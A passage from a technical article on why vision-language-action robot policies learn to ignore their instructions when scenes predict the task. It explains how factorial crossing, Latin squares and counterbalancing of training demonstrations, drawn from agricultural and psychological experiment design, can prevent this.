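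The comparison between suites is also confounded, because they differ in more than how much their scenes reveal. Goal includes jobs such as turning on a stove, while every task in Object involves picking something up and putting it down. Xie and Alanwar tried to isolate the cause by painting a small square in the corner of every Goal training image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The image now identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. If that were enough to produce a shortcut, the policy trained on these images should have ignored its instructions, as the policies trained on Object did.

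The policy still followed the instruction when the square disagreed with it, completing the instructed task in 92 percent of trials, compared with 93 percent for a control policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task indicated by the square only 7 to 8 percent of the time. Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the pretrained model could already use language well enough to fit the demonstrations, so it had little to gain by learning the colours. In Object, by contrast, the arrangement of the objects reveals the task, and the pretrained vision network already represents that arrangement.

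This is one experiment with one kind of cue, but it fits the earlier distinction between how predictive a cue is and how available it is. Whether a policy takes a shortcut that its data allow also depends on what it could extract from images and words before that training. Engineers can't rely on those existing abilities to prevent shortcuts, though, because the policies that failed on LIBERO-CF had language pretraining too.

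### When the scene is a good guide

One could object that ignoring a redundant instruction does no harm. If the blue kitchen always means "open the drawer", a robot that acts on the kitchen alone will do the right thing every time. It may even be more reliable. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the instructions on Object with gibberish, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97 to 100 percent of its tasks, while π0.5, which relies more on the words, completed only 62 to 72 percent. In a noisy kitchen, a robot that does the usual job when it mishears a request might be preferable to one that does nothing useful.

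The objection holds as long as the scene and the goal agree, but the people giving the instructions can choose a different goal. Fang and colleagues reply that developers can't anticipate every task a user will need, and that new objects and goals inevitably appear after deployment. Users fine-tune a VLA on a few tasks because they expect its pretraining to cover others. To imitate this, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 real demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the left or right cup, the robot went for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. After similarly lopsided training with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, it went for the wrong can in only one of 20 trials. Users couldn't easily tell in advance which of these cases theirs resembled.

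People also change their minds during a task, and the policies in the *ReSteer* experiments handled this badly. A newer study, *DeRail* (2026), varied when the instruction changed on tasks from LIBERO-Goal. π0.5 completed the new task 90.0 percent of the time when the change came at step 10, but only 34.4 percent of the time when it came at step 25. By then the arm's position reveals the old goal, much as the layout reveals the goal in the other suites.

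The same study fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still" and then gave that instruction partway through a task. If the gripper was already close to an object, the robot tended to carry on and grasp it.

A machine that does one job in one place can safely ignore what people say to it if it has a separate off switch. It also doesn't need a language model, because a start button is enough. People pay for a robot that takes instructions because they expect to want different things from it in the same room.

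## Crossing scenes with goals, fully and in part

To fix her first dataset, the engineer still needs only 100 demonstrations, but she should record 25 for each of the four combinations of kitchen and request instead of 50 for each of two. Pairing every scene with every goal is called crossing, and the theory behind it comes from farm trials.

### The factorial experiment

In statistics, a factor is anything an experimenter varies, a level is one of the values it takes, and a cell is a combination of levels, one from each factor. The kitchen dataset has two factors, scene and goal, with two levels each, so it has four cells. A full factorial experiment collects data for every cell.

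The agricultural station at Rothamsted, in England, laid out a barley trial this way in 1852, but later experimenters tended to make a few simple comparisons instead. Fisher (1926), a statistician at Rothamsted, argued for the full grid in *The arrangement of field experiments*, calling the rule that experimenters should ask one question at a time "wholly mistaken". Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, quotes the passage and imagines a dispute between two researchers. One tests fertilisers on a single variety of a crop, while the other tests varieties at a single level of fertiliser. After three years the second researcher announces a better variety, but nobody knows whether the fertiliser results apply to it, or whether it is still the best variety at the level of fertiliser that the first researcher now recommends. Testing every variety at every level would have answered both questions.

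Yates also shows how to separate the effects of two factors. In a trial on peas, the total yield was 317.3 with no fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 without potash but only 19.6 with it. The main effect of nitrogen is the average of the two increases, 33.7. The interaction is half the difference between them, −14.1, and it measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

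The same arithmetic distinguishes the rules a network could learn in the kitchens. In the table below, 1 means the robot opens the drawer and 0 means it washes the cup. The effect of the request is how much this value changes when the request changes from the cup to the drawer, and the effect of the kitchen is how much it changes when the kitchen changes from white to blue.

| Rule | Blue, drawer request | Blue, cup request | White, drawer request | White, cup request | Effect of request | Effect of kitchen | Interaction |
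|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the request | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wash the cup only if the kitchen is white and the request is for the cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | −½ |

The engineer's first dataset filled only the first and last of the four cells, where all three rules agree. Its only comparison was 1 against 0, and that difference could equally be due to the request or the kitchen. With all four cells filled, only the first rule fits the data.

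A good policy shows no interaction between scene and goal in this table because the table records only which job the robot does. How the robot should move depends on both factors, since the cup may be in a different place in each kitchen.

Crossing also makes each recording more informative. Fisher (1934), in *The Contributions of Rothamsted to the Development of the Science of Statistics*, compares three separate experiments of 48 plots each with one factorial experiment of 144 plots. In the factorial experiment, all 144 plots help to answer all three questions, and the answers hold more widely because each was tested under a variety of conditions. Likewise, a recording of the drawer in the white kitchen gives another example of what a drawer request means and is also evidence against the rule that white walls call for washing a cup. The main drawback is that the engineer has to spend time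 resetting the furniture more often.

### What balance requires

Full crossing with equal numbers in every cell makes the scene and the goal independent:

p(scene, goal) = p(scene) p(goal)

The scene then gives no information about the goal, so H(G|S) = H(G), where G is the goal and S is the scene. If each goal also calls for a different action, the instruction adds H(G) bits of information, the most it can add for that mix of goals.

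The engineer also needs the goals to be about equally common within each scene. If 90 percent of the requests in each kitchen were for the drawer, kitchen and request would be independent, but a robot that always opened the drawer would still be right 90 percent of the time. Equal numbers of each goal across the whole dataset aren't enough, since the first kitchen dataset had 50 drawer requests and 50 cup requests.

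Designers of training data learned this in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. The problem there was the reverse of the robot's, because models could often guess the answer from the question and had little reason to use the picture. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that in the leading dataset "tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of questions beginning "What sport is". Each question needed different answers for different pictures. They point out that making all answers equally common overall would not have helped, because a question's wording would still have predicted its answer.

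### Why the demonstrator should not choose the goal

In the same dataset, workers chose their own questions while looking at the picture, so they asked whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. A model that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the picture, would be right 87 percent of the time.

A person demonstrating tasks to a robot would probably do something similar. If she chose when to do each task, she might open the drawer when it is already ajar and wash the cup when it is next to the sink. Even if she demonstrated each request equally often in each kitchen, the positions of the drawer and the cup would predict what she did, and a network could learn to use them instead of the request.

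The 1852 barley trial had a related flaw. It crossed its fertilisers fully, but put each source of nitrogen in its own strip of the field. All four plots that received rape cake, a fertiliser made from pressed seeds, did better than all four plots without nitrogen. Yates notes that this might have been evidence for rape cake if the plots had been placed at random. Because they were in strips, richer soil at one end of the field could also explain the difference. Fisher later set out three principles for experiments: replication, grouping similar plots, and assigning treatments at random. *A fresh look at the basic principles of the design* credits him with originating only the last, as the other two were already in use.

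To assign requests at random, the engineer arranges the kitchen, moves the robot to its starting position and only then finds out which request to demonstrate. If she learned the request earlier, she might unconsciously arrange things to suit it. Tossing a coin each time would work in a large dataset, but in ten recordings it gives a split of 8 to 2 or worse about one time in nine. She can avoid this by using a shuffled pack of cards for each kitchen, with equal numbers of each request in the pack. Fisher's randomised blocks work the same way, with one plot of every treatment in each block, in random order.

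### Balanced pairs of pictures

Goyal and colleagues fixed their dataset by finding a second picture for each question. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. In about 9 percent of cases, their most common answer was the same as before. The result, VQA v2, pairs most of its questions with two similar pictures that have different answers. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had done this earlier for yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes.

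A model that is given only the question must give the same answer for both pictures in a pair, so it can be right about at most one of them. Three leading models of the time, trained on the original data, scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on the balanced questions than on the original ones. Training on the same amount of balanced data raised their scores on the balanced questions by only 1.6 to 1.9 points. Doubling that amount added a further 2.4 to 3.1 points, so balancing the data did not remove the need for enough of it. These models lacked the pretraining that today's models have, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over.

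### Impossible cells

Some combinations make no sense. For 22 percent of the original questions, the workers reported that none of the 24 pictures was suitable. Sometimes the picture lacked something the question required, such as a woman for "What is the woman doing?" In other cases the answer hardly ever changes, as with the colour of a banana. Goyal and colleagues expected more pictures to reduce this figure, but never to zero.

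If only the white kitchen has a dishwasher, the engineer can't record "load the dishwasher" in the blue one. Scene and goal are then no longer independent, but this does little harm if each kitchen still has more than one possible goal. If she records three requests equally often in the white kitchen and two in the blue one, the instruction still adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about the goal in the first and 1 bit in the second. If a scene has only one possible goal, the instruction adds nothing, so she should add something else for the robot to work on or leave the room out.

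She also needs to find the impossible cells before she tests the robot. Otherwise she might blame its language skills when it fails to reach a shelf that is too high for its arm.

### Several tasks in one layout

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, applied full crossing to the simulated LIBERO tasks, most of which have a layout that no other task uses. They kept each layout unchanged and wrote new instructions for it, such as putting the bowl on the stove instead of on the plate. For every new task, they checked in the simulator that the robot could grasp the object and reach the destination. This added 59 tasks to the original 40.

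A policy that ignored the instruction could succeed at most a tenth of the time on LIBERO-Goal, which has ten tasks. When one layout has k equally common tasks, the limit is 1/k, and a higher score shows that the policy is using the instruction at least sometimes.

π0.5 completed 93.8 percent of trials on the original tasks and 21.4 percent on the new ones. The results depended on which part of the instruction had changed.

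| What the new instruction changed | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The type of object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Which of two identical objects to pick up | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action (opening a drawer) | 3 | 31.7% |
| The target location | 13 | 0% |

Hou and Zhao conclude from the last row, which covers 260 trials, that the model almost completely ignores descriptions of target locations, but that seems too general. Twelve of the thirteen tasks used layouts from LIBERO-Spatial, where every original task puts a bowl on a plate, so the words "on the plate" carried no information in those scenes. In LIBERO-Goal, the original tasks include putting the same bowl on the plate, on the stove and on top of the cabinet, and π0.5 completed 97 percent of trials in that suite. The model seems to use the description of the target location in a scene where its training data required it, though it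 failed all 20 trials of the one new target task in that suite.

### Why adding tasks helped so little

Hou and Zhao then wrote scripts to generate demonstrations of some of the new tasks and trained π0.5 on them.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Tested on | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new task | 56 | That task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new tasks, 1 original | 300 | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
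| The same 5 new tasks, 40 original | about 2,000 | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new tasks | about 2,400 | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| The same 16 new tasks, 40 original | 4,093 | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90 percent success rate is not evidence of instruction following, since a policy trained on one task can succeed by memorising it, as Hou and Zhao say. The 28 percent is weak evidence. If all the tasks in that run shared a layout, a policy that ignored the instruction could have averaged up to 20 percent on the five new tasks, and 14 successes in 50 trials is not clearly better than that.

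Hou and Zhao call the fall from 28 to 4 percent a dilution effect. When a crossed scene makes up a small part of the data, ignoring the instruction there adds little to the average loss. The policy also gets less training on each new task. Both runs lasted 200,000 training steps with 8 examples per step. Assuming about 50 demonstrations per new task, each new task accounted for roughly 270,000 examples in the smaller run but only about 40,000 in the larger one. The run on one task used 160,000 examples. The policy may have failed in the larger run simply because it had too little training on the new tasks, and sampling them more often could fix that.

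A lack of practice can't explain the earlier drop from 90 to 28 percent, because each new task received more practice in the second run than in the first. π0.5 had already learned the ten tasks that share one scene in LIBERO-Goal, so the full model has enough capacity for that many. This is evidence against Hou and Zhao's suggestion that current models have a fundamental limitation in learning many instructions for the same scene. A shortage of demonstrations isn't a convincing explanation either, because the 16 new tasks had about 150 demonstrations each, three times as many as LIBERO provides, and the policy still failed almost every trial on the tasks it had trained on.

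The training set-up is therefore the most likely cause. Hou and Zhao used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights, and they used small batches on a single graphics card. They did not try training the whole network or giving the new tasks a larger share of each batch, so their experiments can't show which change would help. The experiments do show that adding some crossed tasks to a large confounded dataset can leave the policy almost as unresponsive as before. After training on the 45-task mixture, π0.5 completed 22.8 percent of trials across all 59 new tasks, compared with 21.4 percent at the start.

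### Filling only part of the grid

A full grid of N factors with k levels each has kᴺ cells, which soon becomes too many to record. Showing every level at least once takes only about kN changes to the set-up. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which cells to fill. The grids below show four of its designs, and a newer one called V, for four scenes and four goals. An x marks a cell with recordings.

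```
           Diagonal   L          Stair      Random     V
goal       1 2 3 4    1 2 3 4    1 2 3 4    1 2 3 4    1 2 3 4
scene 1    x . . .    x x x x    x . . .    . x . x    x . . .
scene 2    . x . .    x . . .    x x . .    . . x .    x x . .
scene 3    . . x .    x . . .    . x x .    x . x x    x x x .
scene 4    . . . x    x . . .    . . x x    . x . .    x . x x
```

The diagonal changes every factor at each step and never reuses a level. The L starts from one base cell and varies one factor at a time, always returning to the base. The stair also changes one factor at a time, but each change starts from the previous cell.

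Gao and colleagues varied features of the surroundings and the objects, such as table texture, table height and container type, but kept the robot's task the same, so they were not studying instructions. In simulation, with two factors of ten levels each, the diagonal, L and stair designs all did nearly as well as the full grid, with 20 changes instead of 100. With five factors, only the stair design clearly beat random selection.

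A real robot learned to put a fork into a container from 160 demonstrations collected with the L design. On pairs of changes that it had seen only separately, it succeeded in 59 of 90 trials when training also included BridgeData V2, a large collection of earlier robot recordings, and in 28 of 90 without it. A policy trained on the earlier recordings and 160 demonstrations with no variation succeeded in 22 of 90. The stair design did best in two unfamiliar kitchens, with 31 successes in 40 trials against 24 for the L.

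### When a diagonal is safe

A diagonal did nearly as well as the full grid in those two-factor simulations, but the engineer's first dataset was also a diagonal, and the robot trained on it ignored her. The two cases differ in whether the factors determine the job. Suppose a robot always picks up a block, and each table texture is paired with one block position. The texture then indicates roughly where the block will be, but the simulator shifted the block slightly in every episode, so a policy had to look at the block to grasp it. And the job was to pick up the block regardless of the texture. In the engineer's data, either the kitchen or the instruction alone is enough to identify the job, and the two indicate different jobs as soon as someone makes a new request.

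In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) used this weakness of the diagonal to measure which words in an instruction a policy relies on. Their instructions, such as "grasp the smallest red cube on the left of the table", vary in five factors. There are six verbs, six sizes, six colours, six objects and five positions, which makes 6,480 instructions. To compare two factors, they trained a policy on 300 demonstrations in which each level of one factor always came with the same level of the other. For example, blue objects might always be stars and red ones always cups.

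They then asked for a combination that broke the pattern. For colour against object, the robot might hear "grasp the blue cup" when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. Reaching for the star meant that colour had won, and reaching for the cup meant that the type of object had. If N₁ trials follow the first factor and N₂ the second, the factor dominance rate is

FDR = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

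It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that neither factor dominates. A vision-language model classified the videos and agreed with human judges on 88.7 percent of a small sample.

Colour beat object by 0.18 to 0.57 in all six models that Qi and colleagues tested. The margin was largest for π0.5, which followed the colour in about 79 percent of the trials where it followed either colour or object. Colour beat size by at least 0.31 in every model. They rank the factors by number of such wins: colour, object, position, verb and size. Only OpenVLA-OFT clearly departs from this order. The top and bottom of the ranking are more certain than the middle. In five of the six models, colour beat the verb by less than 0.07, and some of the middle places change if a win requires a margin of 0.10 instead of 0.05.

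These results concern conflicts between parts of an instruction, while the engineer is worried about conflicts between the instruction and the scene. But they show that a network trained on a diagonal relies on whichever of the two cues was already easier for it to use.

### The V design

Qi and colleagues used their ranking to decide which cells to record. Their V design combines the stair with one extra column. In that column the weaker factor stays fixed while the dominant one takes every value. If the factors are verb and colour, for example, the robot sees one verb applied to objects of every colour, so colour can't predict the verb there. On a 4 by 4 grid this fills 9 of the 16 cells. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds a row and another diagonal, which would make 14.)

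They tested V on a real robot arm with GR00T N1.7. In each of three tasks, the instructions varied in two factors, such as the colour of a bun and the steamer basket to put it in, and each factor had four possible values. Each result below comes from 48 trials covering all 16 instructions.

| Task and number of demonstrations | L | Random | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buns, 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
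| Buns, 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Pizza sauces, 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Cups, 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

On the bun task, V with 100 demonstrations beat both alternatives with 200, though its lead over random selection was only three trials. In simulations that varied all five factors, V with 400 demonstrations beat both alternatives with 800. When only verb and size varied together, however, π0.5 succeeded 51 percent of the time with V and 68 percent with random selection, which Qi and colleagues attribute to size being hard to judge.

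V also beat the full grid on the bun task with 100 demonstrations. The full grid spread them over 16 cells, which left about six per instruction, while V used nine cells and had about eleven per instruction. So when demonstrations are limited, it can be better to leave some cells empty than to put only a few demonstrations in every cell.

The experiments don't show how much of V's advantage comes from knowing which factor is weaker. V also covers more combinations than the L, and Qi and colleagues did not compare V with the stair, which did best in the earlier study, or with a version that put the extra column on the wrong factor.

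### Which partial designs keep scene and goal apart

The table below gives the measures from the kitchen example for the drawn grids, assuming that every filled cell has the same number of recordings and that each goal calls for a different action.

| Design | Cells filled | Scenes with only one goal | Bits the instruction adds | Best scene-only policy is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
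| L | 7 | 3 | 1.14 | 57% |
| Stair | 7 | 1 | 0.86 | 57% |
| Random (as drawn) | 7 | 2 | 0.96 | 57% |
| V | 9 | 1 | 1.28 | 44% |
| Full grid | 16 | 0 | 2 | 25% |

Every design here except the diagonal lets a statistician separate the effects of scene and goal, if those effects simply add up. This works because one can get from any filled cell to any other by moving along rows and columns and stopping only at filled cells. Yates thought this assumption of additivity unsatisfactory in biology, though more justified in manufacturing. It is doubtful for robots too, because the right movement depends on the scene and the goal together.

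The L looks better than the stair when measured by the average number of bits, but all of its information comes from scene 1. Every other scene appears only with goal 1, so a policy can fit the data perfectly by following instructions in scene 1 and doing goal 1 everywhere else.

Gao and colleagues happened to test this arrangement on a small scale. They combined recordings of one task, putting a fork into a container, under varied conditions with recordings of a second task, taking the fork out, under the base conditions only, which makes an L with two goals. When they asked for the second task under the varied conditions, the policy failed. They suggest the second task may have needed some variation of its own. The trial was preliminary, and the policy received its goal as a picture instead of in words, but it is the closest either study comes to crossing scenes with goals.

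A safer minimum is to record at least two goals in every scene and every goal in at least two scenes, with all the filled cells linked. The stair almost meets this condition. Adding goal 4 in scene 1 closes it into a ring of eight cells, half the full grid, in which the instruction adds 1 bit in every scene. V needs a similar repair because its first scene has only one goal. Even then, a policy could learn to choose only between the two goals it has seen in each scene, so the engineer should test some of the empty cells before relying on them. If the robot fails there, she can record those cells or create examples for them artificially.

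She should also keep a list of the cells she left empty. Fisher described experiments that deliberately confounded minor comparisons with soil differences in order to measure the important ones more precisely. He observed that later workers were sometimes tempted to draw conclusions from the confounded comparisons. Another team that fine-tunes a robot on her recordings could make the same mistake if it receives only a count of scenes and goals.

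## Counterbalancing features that should not matter

The camera position, the time of day and the number of words in a request should not determine what a robot does. But a network can use any of them as a shortcut if they are correlated with the goal. Recording every combination of these features with every goal soon takes too many recordings. Four goals, four camera positions and four times of day already make 64 combinations. Psychologists have the same problem with features of their experiments that they aren't studying, and they often deal with it by counterbalancing.

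### Orders, items and Latin squares

Suppose everyone in a mock trial judges an attractive defendant first and an unattractive one second. Any difference between the verdicts could come from the order. The standard remedy, according to a psychology textbook page from Crump Lab, is to test different participants in different orders. *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm* describes an experiment that counterbalances test items using two lists. In one list, the odd-numbered items appear in the first condition and the even-numbered items in the second. In the other, the conditions are swapped. Every item therefore appears in both conditions, but no participant sees it twice.

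Counterbalancing means arranging the training recordings so that an incidental feature, such as camera position, occurs equally often with every goal. An engineer could instead keep the camera in one place, which stops its position from predicting the goal, but the robot may then fail when someone moves the camera. Filming from many positions doesn't help if each position goes with a single goal. Picking a position at random for each recording makes position and goal independent on average, but not exactly so in a small dataset. Counterbalancing makes the counts exactly equal. When there are several incidental features, it also requires less than full crossing, because each feature has to be balanced against the goal but not every combination of features has to occur.

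A Latin square can do this with fewer cases than testing every combination. Richardson (2018), in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, defines it as a square grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column. The French agronomist Cretté de Palluel used one in the 1780s to compare four diets for sheep of four breeds. Each month for four months, he slaughtered one sheep of each breed, with one on each diet, so he needed 16 sheep instead of 64.

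Here is a Latin square for the engineer's kitchen, with wiping the table and closing the window as two extra goals. Each row is one day's recording.

```
            Morning   Noon      Afternoon   Evening
Camera 1    drawer    cup       window      table
Camera 2    cup       table     drawer      window
Camera 3    table     window    cup         drawer
Camera 4    window    drawer    table       cup
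```

Every goal occurs once with each camera position and once at each time of day. Every goal also comes directly after each of the other three exactly once, because one job can leave traces visible at the start of the next. If the drawer usually came after the cup, a wet cup beside the sink would predict a drawer request. The simplest Latin square has this fault. It shifts the same sequence by one place in each row (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), so B comes right after A in three of the four rows.

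But a single Latin square is not enough for training data, because the camera and the time of day together determine the goal, even though neither predicts it alone. For example, the only goal filmed by camera 2 in the morning is washing the cup. Both cues are visible in the same image, so the instruction adds no information about the goal. In Richardson's statistical terms, the effect of the treatment is confounded with the interaction between rows and columns. An experimenter may have reason to think this interaction is small, but a neural network can learn any combination of cues that fits the data.

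The engineer can fix this by recording a second square in which each cell has a different goal from the one it had in the first, for example by replacing drawer with cup, cup with table, table with window and window with drawer. Each combination of camera and time then has two equally common goals, so the instruction adds 1 bit of information about the goal. Recording two more squares in the same way covers all 64 combinations of camera, time and goal and raises this to 2 bits.

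### Datasets made of smaller datasets

Few large robot datasets follow one engineer's plan. Open X-Embodiment, the public collection that Xing and colleagues analysed, combines recordings that many laboratories made separately. Xing and colleagues explain mathematically how shortcuts arise from pooling such data.

They divide everything that varies between recordings into two groups. The task-relevant factors, u, influence the right action and include the instruction and the position of the target object. The task-irrelevant factors, v, include the camera viewpoint and the background. A shortcut becomes possible when u and v are not independent in the training data.

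Next, they treat the whole dataset as an equal mixture of sub-datasets and assume that u and v are independent within each one. The two can still be related in the mixture, because a viewpoint may reveal which laboratory made a recording, and the laboratory indicates which tasks are likely. To measure the strength of the relation, they use normalised mutual information:

Ī(u,v) = 2I(u;v) / (H(u) + H(v))

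This is 0 when u and v are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Suppose there are two laboratories with no tasks and no viewpoints in common. The viewpoint then reveals the laboratory but nothing more about the task, so I(u;v) is 1 bit. The entropy of u in the mixture is the average of its entropies in the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which laboratory it was:

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂)) / 2

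The same holds for v. Substituting these values gives

Ī(u,v) = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂)

C measures the variety within the sub-datasets. If each laboratory has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and one viewpoint, C is 4 and Ī falls to 0.5.

In the second case, the viewpoint still provides 1 bit of information about the task. It rules out half of the tasks, as before, and Ī is lower only because identifying a task now takes more bits in total. Variety within each laboratory still helps, because the network now needs 2 bits from the instruction to choose among the four tasks. Once it has learned to use instructions for that purpose, the viewpoint is less useful to it.

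Overlap between the laboratories reduces the shared information itself. Let K be the proportion of each sub-dataset that consists of values found in both, added up over the two factors and the two sub-datasets, so that it runs from 0 to 4. Xing and colleagues derive the bound

Ī(u,v) ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

Suppose laboratory A films only bananas from the left and laboratory B films only watermelons from the right. Ī is then 1. Each laboratory now replaces half of its recordings with recordings of a carrot. Each has two equally common objects, so C is 2, and the carrot makes up half of each sub-dataset, so K is 1. The upper bound on Ī is therefore 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The actual value is lower, at 1/2.5 = 0.4, because a viewpoint now gives half a bit of information about the object, while H(u) is 1.5 bits and H(v) is 1 bit. The instruction added no information before the replacement, but now adds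 1 bit from either viewpoint.

The bound needs a condition that Xing and colleagues do not state. Their proof treats shared values as uninformative, which is guaranteed if those values are equally common in both sub-datasets but can fail otherwise. Suppose two laboratories record drawers and cups in blue and white kitchens, with object and kitchen independent within each laboratory. In one laboratory, 90 percent of recordings are in a blue kitchen and 90 percent are of drawers. In the other, both figures are 10 percent. Both laboratories have recordings of both objects and both kitchens, so K is 4 and the bound is 0. But 41 percent of the pooled recordings show a drawer in a blue kitchen and 41 percent show a cup in a white one. Someone who guessed the goal from the kitchen would be right 82 percent of the time, and Ī is 0.32. Each laboratory's data would pass a check for independence, so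 whoever combines the datasets has to check the mixture too.

### What happened when viewpoints went with tasks

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate. They built two sub-datasets, each pairing one range of camera angles with one set of starting positions for the bowl, and tested the trained policies on the opposite pairings. People watched videos of the trials and gave each a score of 1 if the robot clearly took the shortcut, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the right task, whether or not it succeeded.

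They trained MiniVLA (a small VLA), π0 and a policy that receives no instruction. All three went from relying entirely on the viewpoint to sometimes succeeding on the new pairings when the range of angles within each sub-dataset was wider or the two ranges were closer together. The shortcut disappeared before the successes began. Adding more bowl positions also helped the two VLAs, but not the policy without instructions.

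These experiments show that an irrelevant feature can determine what a policy does, but they are a weak test of whether the policy uses its instructions. Xing and colleagues removed the second bowl that LIBERO-Spatial normally includes, so the image alone showed where to reach. They also chose camera angles around the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so an engineer can't use the results to estimate how much variety she would need.

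More varied training data can be less balanced, as an experiment by Xing and colleagues shows. They raised the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each of ten tasks its own, and MiniVLA's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. By a count of viewpoints, the new dataset was five times as diverse, but each viewpoint now identified its task completely. It provided all 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten tasks, up from 1 bit when five tasks shared each viewpoint.

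Other teams have since found the same kind of failure. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, tied one group of tasks to views from the left and another to views from the right. Their baseline vision-language-action model never succeeded after they swapped the views, and its shortcut score was 0.73. Gerigk and colleagues also paired tasks with viewpoints, and their models took the shortcut in anywhere from none to all of the trials.

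### A third object as a bridge

The real robot mentioned earlier, which followed the camera position, did need its instruction to know what to do. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag there, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, which they call "bridge" data because it gives the two sets something in common.

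| Training data | Shortcut score on swapped pairings | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The result in the second row is useful because the robot still had no demonstrations of the missing combinations, the tissue bag from the right and the snack bag from the left. Adding the third object gave each viewpoint two possible goals, so the viewpoint no longer determined what to do. A policy could still have fitted the data by choosing only between the two objects it had seen from each side, but this one apparently did not.

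The experiment is small, with ten trials per condition, and Xing and colleagues report no control with the same number of extra demonstrations from one side only. Some of the gain in success could therefore come from having more demonstrations. That is less likely to explain why the shortcut score fell to zero, because more recordings of the same pairings would have left the viewpoint just as informative.

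The last row of the table required no new filming. Xing and colleagues used an image model to generate a picture of each frame's moment from the other camera's position. This covers the missing pairings directly, but it did less well than the third object.

They also tried swapping the objects. Bananas had appeared only in views from the left with a yellow tablecloth, and watermelons only in views from the right without one. Software cut the target object out of each frame, filled in the background, pasted in the other object and put the original back elsewhere as a distraction. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 on the real robot and from 1.0 in a similar simulated test. Viewpoint and tablecloth had both varied with the object, and the swap broke both links, so no one had to work out which of the two the policy was using.

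### The wording of the instruction

Instructions have incidental features too. Suppose the engineer writes all the drawer requests and keeps them short, like "open drawer", while a colleague writes all the cup requests and makes them long and polite. A network could learn to open the drawer for short requests and wash the cup for long ones. The robot would then wash the cup when the family says "could you please open the drawer for me".

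The measures of necessity do not reveal this problem, because the instruction adds a full bit of information in each kitchen and a scene-only policy does no better than chance. The wording adds nothing once the goal is known, because each goal has its own style. So the engineer has to check separately that length, politeness and sentence pattern do not predict the goal.

Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues counted the instructions in five datasets used to train or test VLAs (*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, 2026).

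| Dataset | Instructions | Distinct instructions | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the instructions in each dataset are distinct. This repetition is not a fault in itself, since a robot needs many demonstrations of each goal. The datasets' recognisable styles matter more for counterbalancing. RT-1 leaves out articles, as in "move sponge near orange can", while TacoPlay includes them, as in "put the purple block on the table". One grammatical pattern accounts for 24 percent of TacoPlay's distinct instructions. Xing and colleagues found that only 165 of about 182,000 instructions in Open X-Embodiment appear in more than one sub-dataset. A network could therefore often infer from the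 style alone which laboratory an instruction came from, and use that to predict the likely tasks and movements. The audit covers only text, so it can't show whether any policy does this.

One word in an instruction can also make another redundant. Wanna and colleagues report that in the RT-1 data, people often ask the robot to pick up a banana but never to move one, and they use "knock" mostly for can-shaped objects. A network that recognises "banana" can therefore ignore the verb. The remedy is to cross verbs with objects, using the method described earlier.

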